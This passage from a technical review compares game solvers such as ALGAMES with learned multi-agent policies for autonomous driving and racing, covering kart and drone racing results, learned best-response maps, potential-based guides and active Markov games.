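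### What each approach needs and gives

The table compares a typical solver, such as ALGAMES, with a typical MARL policy, such as Gigaflow's.

| | Game solver | MARL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Formulas for the dynamics, constraints and every player's utility, plus a starting guess | A simulator, a reward for each player and many varied scenes |
| Output | Plans or policies for the current scene | One policy for all scenes like those in training |
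| Time of computation | During the drive, for every new plan | Almost all before the drive |
| Number of cars | Usually two to four in real time | Up to 150 road users in one simulated world |
| Partial observation | Usually assumes that every player sees the whole scene | The policy acts on its own car's observation |
| Guarantees | Convergence from a close enough guess | None for neural networks in general |
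| Typical failure | Answers late, stops at a poor solution or follows a different equilibrium from the other driver | Fails in unfamiliar traffic or follows conventions that people don't share |
| When a utility changes | Edit the formula and solve again | Train again, unless the changed weight was an input in training |

The last row matters most while engineers are still deciding how a car should behave. If the car passes cyclists too closely, they can raise the penalty for doing so in a solver and see the new plan at once. Gigaflow's policy also allows quick changes because it takes its reward weights as inputs. However, those weights must stay within the range used in training, and adding a new kind of penalty requires another training run.

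A solver also makes it easier to inspect a particular decision. An engineer can check the utilities it used, the plan it predicted for the other car and the gain from any alternative. With a learned policy, the engineer can replay the scene and train a best responder against it, but the policy's output doesn't include a predicted plan for the other car or identify the equilibrium its action depends on.

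Learning a policy is better when a scene contains many road users who see different things. A solver could in principle represent what each driver sees, but that makes the game harder to solve when it already takes a lot of computation. In training, a policy acts on incomplete observations and learns from the results.

### Solvers against learned policies

Few studies have run a game solver and a learned policy on the same task, and most of those are about racing. A race has a clear winner and rewards drivers for blocking, so the findings may not carry over to a merge in which both drivers mainly want to avoid a crash.

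*Hierarchical Control for Head-to-Head Autonomous Racing* (Thakkar, Samyal and colleagues, 2022) compared five controllers in simulated kart races. The rules limited lane changes on straights and made the kart behind responsible for avoiding collisions. Each pair of controllers raced 50 times on an oval and 50 times on a more complex track. The learned controllers had trained only on ovals, for 8 million steps of self-play with PPO.

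Two of the controllers had two layers. The upper layer simplified the race into a game with a few lanes, speed ranges and checkpoints. It searched this game once a second with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and explores the promising ones further. The search produced a target lane and speed for each coming checkpoint. The lower layer steered towards those targets fifty times a second, using a learned policy in one controller and the solution of a linear-quadratic Nash game in the other. Two other controllers followed a fixed racing line, and the last was a single learned policy without an upper layer.

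| Upper layer | Lower layer | Wins on the oval (of 200) | Wins on the complex track (of 200) | At-fault collisions per race | Illegal lane changes per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Learned policy | 191 | 172 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Tree search | Nash solver | 73 | 128 | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| Fixed line | Learned policy | 129 | 74 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Fixed line | Nash solver | 37 | 46 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
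| None | Learned policy | 70 | 71 | 1.32 | 1.92 |

The win totals are sums of the per-track results, because the paper's combined table gives different totals for the two solver-based controllers.

The best controller combined a game search with a learned policy. Two of the controllers shared the tree search, so their races against each other compare learning with solving. The learned version won 49 of 50 races on the oval. On the complex track, where it had not trained, it won only 30 of 50, a margin that chance could easily produce.

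The Nash solver was also at a serious disadvantage in these races. It planned only 0.06 seconds ahead, and a kart at its top speed of 15 metres per second covers less than a metre in that time. Steering had no direct effect on position in its simplified dynamics, so it could avoid other karts only by braking or accelerating. Thakkar and colleagues had also tuned it to give way in close fights. They attribute its losses to these simplifications, so the races provide little evidence about stronger solvers such as ALGAMES.

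*Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because its game solver and learned controller minimise the same cost. It also tests a predict-then-plan controller. Two drones race for up to five laps, and the one that leads for longer wins. The drone behind must avoid collisions but may fly faster.

The game solver beat predict-then-plan at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at higher speeds, because its answers arrived too late. The learned controller beat both, in simulation and with real drones. It learns the game in three steps:

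1. The current networks race each other in simulation from random starting states, with random delays and noise, and the program records the states they reach.
2. From each recorded state, both networks propose a sequence of controls. An optimisation layer replaces each proposal with the closest one that the drone can fly.
3. The program calculates the cost of the two plans and adjusts each network to lower its own cost while treating the other's plan as fixed.

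Like MARL, this method moves the computation from the race to training, but it differentiates a known cost, as a solver does, and aims for an equilibrium. Its third step is still gradient play, so it can cycle, as learners do in other games.

Outside racing, the solver did better in the junction test by Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, but their learned policy had trained only with cars that react to danger. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that evaluation remains concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. Field trials include one of a potential-game method for mixed traffic, reported in *Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed-Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), but a road trial of one method does not show whether the other would have done better.

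### Learning what the other driver wants

One way to combine the approaches is to estimate the other driver's utility from recorded driving and give it to a solver. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* calibrates its game on driver data. Such a method generally starts with initial weights for the utility, solves the game, compares the solution with the recorded driving, and adjusts the weights until the two agree.

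In the speed-matching game, a single observation does not determine driver 2's preferences. Driver 2's best response is $x_2=(d_2+k_2x_1)/(1+k_2)$, where $d_2$ is the preferred speed and $k_2$ the weight on matching. Suppose driver 1 travels at 24 metres per second and driver 2 settles at 27. This fits both a preferred speed of 30 with $k_2=1$ and a preferred speed of 28.5 with $k_2=0.5$. If driver 1 then slows to 20, driver 2 would settle at 25 in the first case and 25.7 in the second, so a second observation can separate them. Real recordings contain noise and mistakes, and a method of this kind treats both as preferences unless its model allows for them.

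### Learning the other driver's best response

A planner can also skip the other driver's utility and learn the response itself. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, train a network $\hat B_2$ that takes the automated car's planned path and returns the other car's controls. The planner then solves two conditions together:

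$$\nabla_{Z_1}L_1(Z_1\mid Z_2)=0,\qquad Z_2=\hat B_2(Z_1).$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the two cars' plans, and $L_1$ is the automated car's Lagrangian, which includes its constraints. Under the first condition, no small change to the automated car's plan helps while the other car's plan stays fixed. The second condition treats the other car's plan as a response to the automated car's plan.

Which game the planner solves depends on whether it keeps the conditions separate. In the speed-matching game, keeping them separate gives the Nash equilibrium, 23.3 and 26.7. Substituting the response into driver 1's cost before minimising gives the leader's solution, 22 and 26. An error in the learned response affects both speeds. If the network always predicts a speed 0.6 metres per second too high, driver 1 chooses 23.7 and expects 27.5 from driver 2, whose real best response is 26.9.

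Rabbani and colleagues prove that a solution is a local generalized Nash equilibrium if the response map is exact. Their proof treats the first condition as showing that the automated car's plan is a local minimum. A zero slope alone does not ensure this, so the solution still needs a curvature check like that of Zhang and Tsiotras.

The training data are another difficulty. Generating examples by solving for best responses requires knowing the other driver's utility. Recorded traffic shows what drivers did, which may not have been a best response.

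Rabbani and colleagues trained the network on 27,067 examples and tested the planner on 1,200 new starting positions in a two-car race around a bend. They compared it with iterative best response and with DGSQP, a solver that handles both cars' conditions together. Unlike the new planner, both of these methods had access to the other car's utility and constraints.

| Method | Solved (%) | Median time (s) | 95th percentile (s) | Solutions that broke the safety distance (%) |
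|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGSQP | 62.0 | 0.70 | 7.34 | 0.8 |
| Iterative best response | 88.4 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| Learned response map | 70.0 | 0.84 | 2.20 | 7.1 |

Excluding unsafe solutions, DGSQP produced a usable plan in 61.5 per cent of cases, iterative best response in 81 per cent and the learned map in 65 per cent. The learned map did well for a method with less information, but it isn't ready to drive a car. Each plan covered only half a second, less than the median time needed to compute it. Most of the learned map's failures came when the program found no plan that satisfied both the constraints and the learned response.

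### Learning a guide for the solver

*α-RACER* learns a summary of the whole game in advance and leaves a small search for the race itself. It describes each car's driving style with five numbers, which set how closely the car follows its line, how fast it goes, and how strongly it overtakes and blocks. The method works as follows:

1. A simulator runs 4,000 races of 50 seconds between three cars with random styles.
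2. One set of networks learns to predict each car's long-run utility $V_i$ from the state and all the styles.
3. Another network learns a function $\Phi$ that changes by nearly the same amount as $V_i$ whenever car $i$ alone changes style. The largest remaining mismatch is $\alpha$.
4. During the race, the car searches for the styles that maximise $\Phi$ in the current state, starting from its previous answer, and an ordinary controller carries out its own style.

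The approximate potential limits how far the result can be from an equilibrium. If the search comes within $\lambda$ of the maximum of $\Phi$, then no change of style by one car can raise $\Phi$ by more than $\lambda$. Car $i$'s own utility can rise by at most $\alpha$ more than that, so

$$V_i(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}^*)-V_i(\theta_i^*,\theta_{-i}^*)\;\le\;\lambda+\alpha,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the chosen styles and $\theta_i'$ is any other style for car $i$. On the training samples, the mismatch had a median of about 2 per cent of the range of utilities and reached up to 10 per cent. The bound covers only these styles, and it relies on networks that estimate the utilities.

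The *α-RACER* car won 73 of 99 races against two cars using iterative best response, and 91 of 99 against two cars using self-play policies. Three equally good cars would win about 33 each. Both kinds of opponent were fairly weak, though. The best-response cars planned only two seconds ahead, so that their computing time would be about the same as the *α-RACER* car's. The self-play cars had trained for 2 million steps, a quarter as many as those in the kart races of Thakkar and colleagues. The best-response and self-play cars never raced each other, so the results don't rank them.

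Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrial Hamiltonian for Two-Player Collision-Avoiding Interactions*, learn a different kind of guide. For each player, the Hamiltonian adds the immediate loss from an action to the effect of that action on future losses:

$$H_i=\ell_i(x,u)+\lambda_i^{\top}f(x,u),$$

where $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes. The co-states $\lambda_i$ measure how much player $i$'s future loss rises with each number in the state. A player who knows them can choose a good action without planning further ahead.

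Future losses in such games can jump between neighbouring states, for example where the passing order changes, and a network tends to smooth over the jump. Zhang and colleagues show that the co-states have a simple structure when the dynamics are linear and collision avoidance dominates the losses. A network can therefore learn them from fewer solved games. Their method chooses which games to solve next by measuring how well the predicted co-states satisfy Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that optimal paths must meet.

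A learned policy can also tell a solver which equilibrium people would expect. Rabbani and colleagues mention games that penalise strategies for straying from a reference policy. With the Kullback–Leibler penalty that SPACeR uses in self-play, a player's best response is

$$p(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\beta},$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the reference probability of action $a$, $u(a)$ its expected utility and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose that in recorded merges the ramp driver yields 90 per cent of the time and the main-road driver goes 90 per cent of the time. With the utilities of the Go-or-Yield merge and $\beta=1$, only one equilibrium remains, in which the main-road car goes with a probability of 99.4 per cent and the ramp car almost always yields. With $\beta=0.5$, an equilibrium in which the ramp car usually goes first appears as well. The designer therefore has to make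 the penalty strong enough to settle the order without overriding what the drivers want.

The learned policy and the optimiser can also swap the roles they had in the kart races. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Guided Model Predictive Control for Preventing Overtakes in Autonomous Racing* (2026), a learned policy guides a defending car, while model predictive control handles the nonlinear dynamics and physical limits.

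### Active Markov games

The last kind of combination keeps learning but changes the game model. Gui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Agents*, train a car together with a varied pool of opponents, all of whom adapt to one another. They call the model an active Markov game. *Supplementary Material for the Active Markov Game Framework* (2026) lets the next state depend on everyone's policies as well as on the current state and actions:

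$$s_{t+1}\sim P_U(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\pi_t).$$

Two sets of policies that choose the same actions now may therefore lead to different next states. This is odd if the state is complete, because a braking car's next position does not depend on what its driver would have done in other states. It makes more sense if the state omits something, such as a driver's intentions.

The addition has a clearer benefit for learning. In the merge, the ramp car's value of going, $3-13q$, depends on the probability $q$ that the main-road car goes, so a critic given only positions and speeds has to keep relearning that value as the main-road car's policy changes. If $q$ is part of the state, the formula stays correct while the other driver learns. On a road, however, the car would have to estimate $q$ from the other car's movements, and a full driving policy is far harder to summarise than one probability.

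The method of Gui and colleagues succeeded in 98 per cent of cases in the CARLA simulator, at junctions without signals and in rare hazardous situations, and *Beyond Rule-Based Agents* gives a collision rate of 2 per cent. Part of the success may come from the reward design, because training was slow and unstable with a single sparse reward and much steadier with more frequent feedback. The paper's named baselines, PPO, DDPG and IPPO, are all reinforcement learning methods, so the test does not compare active Markov games with a solver.
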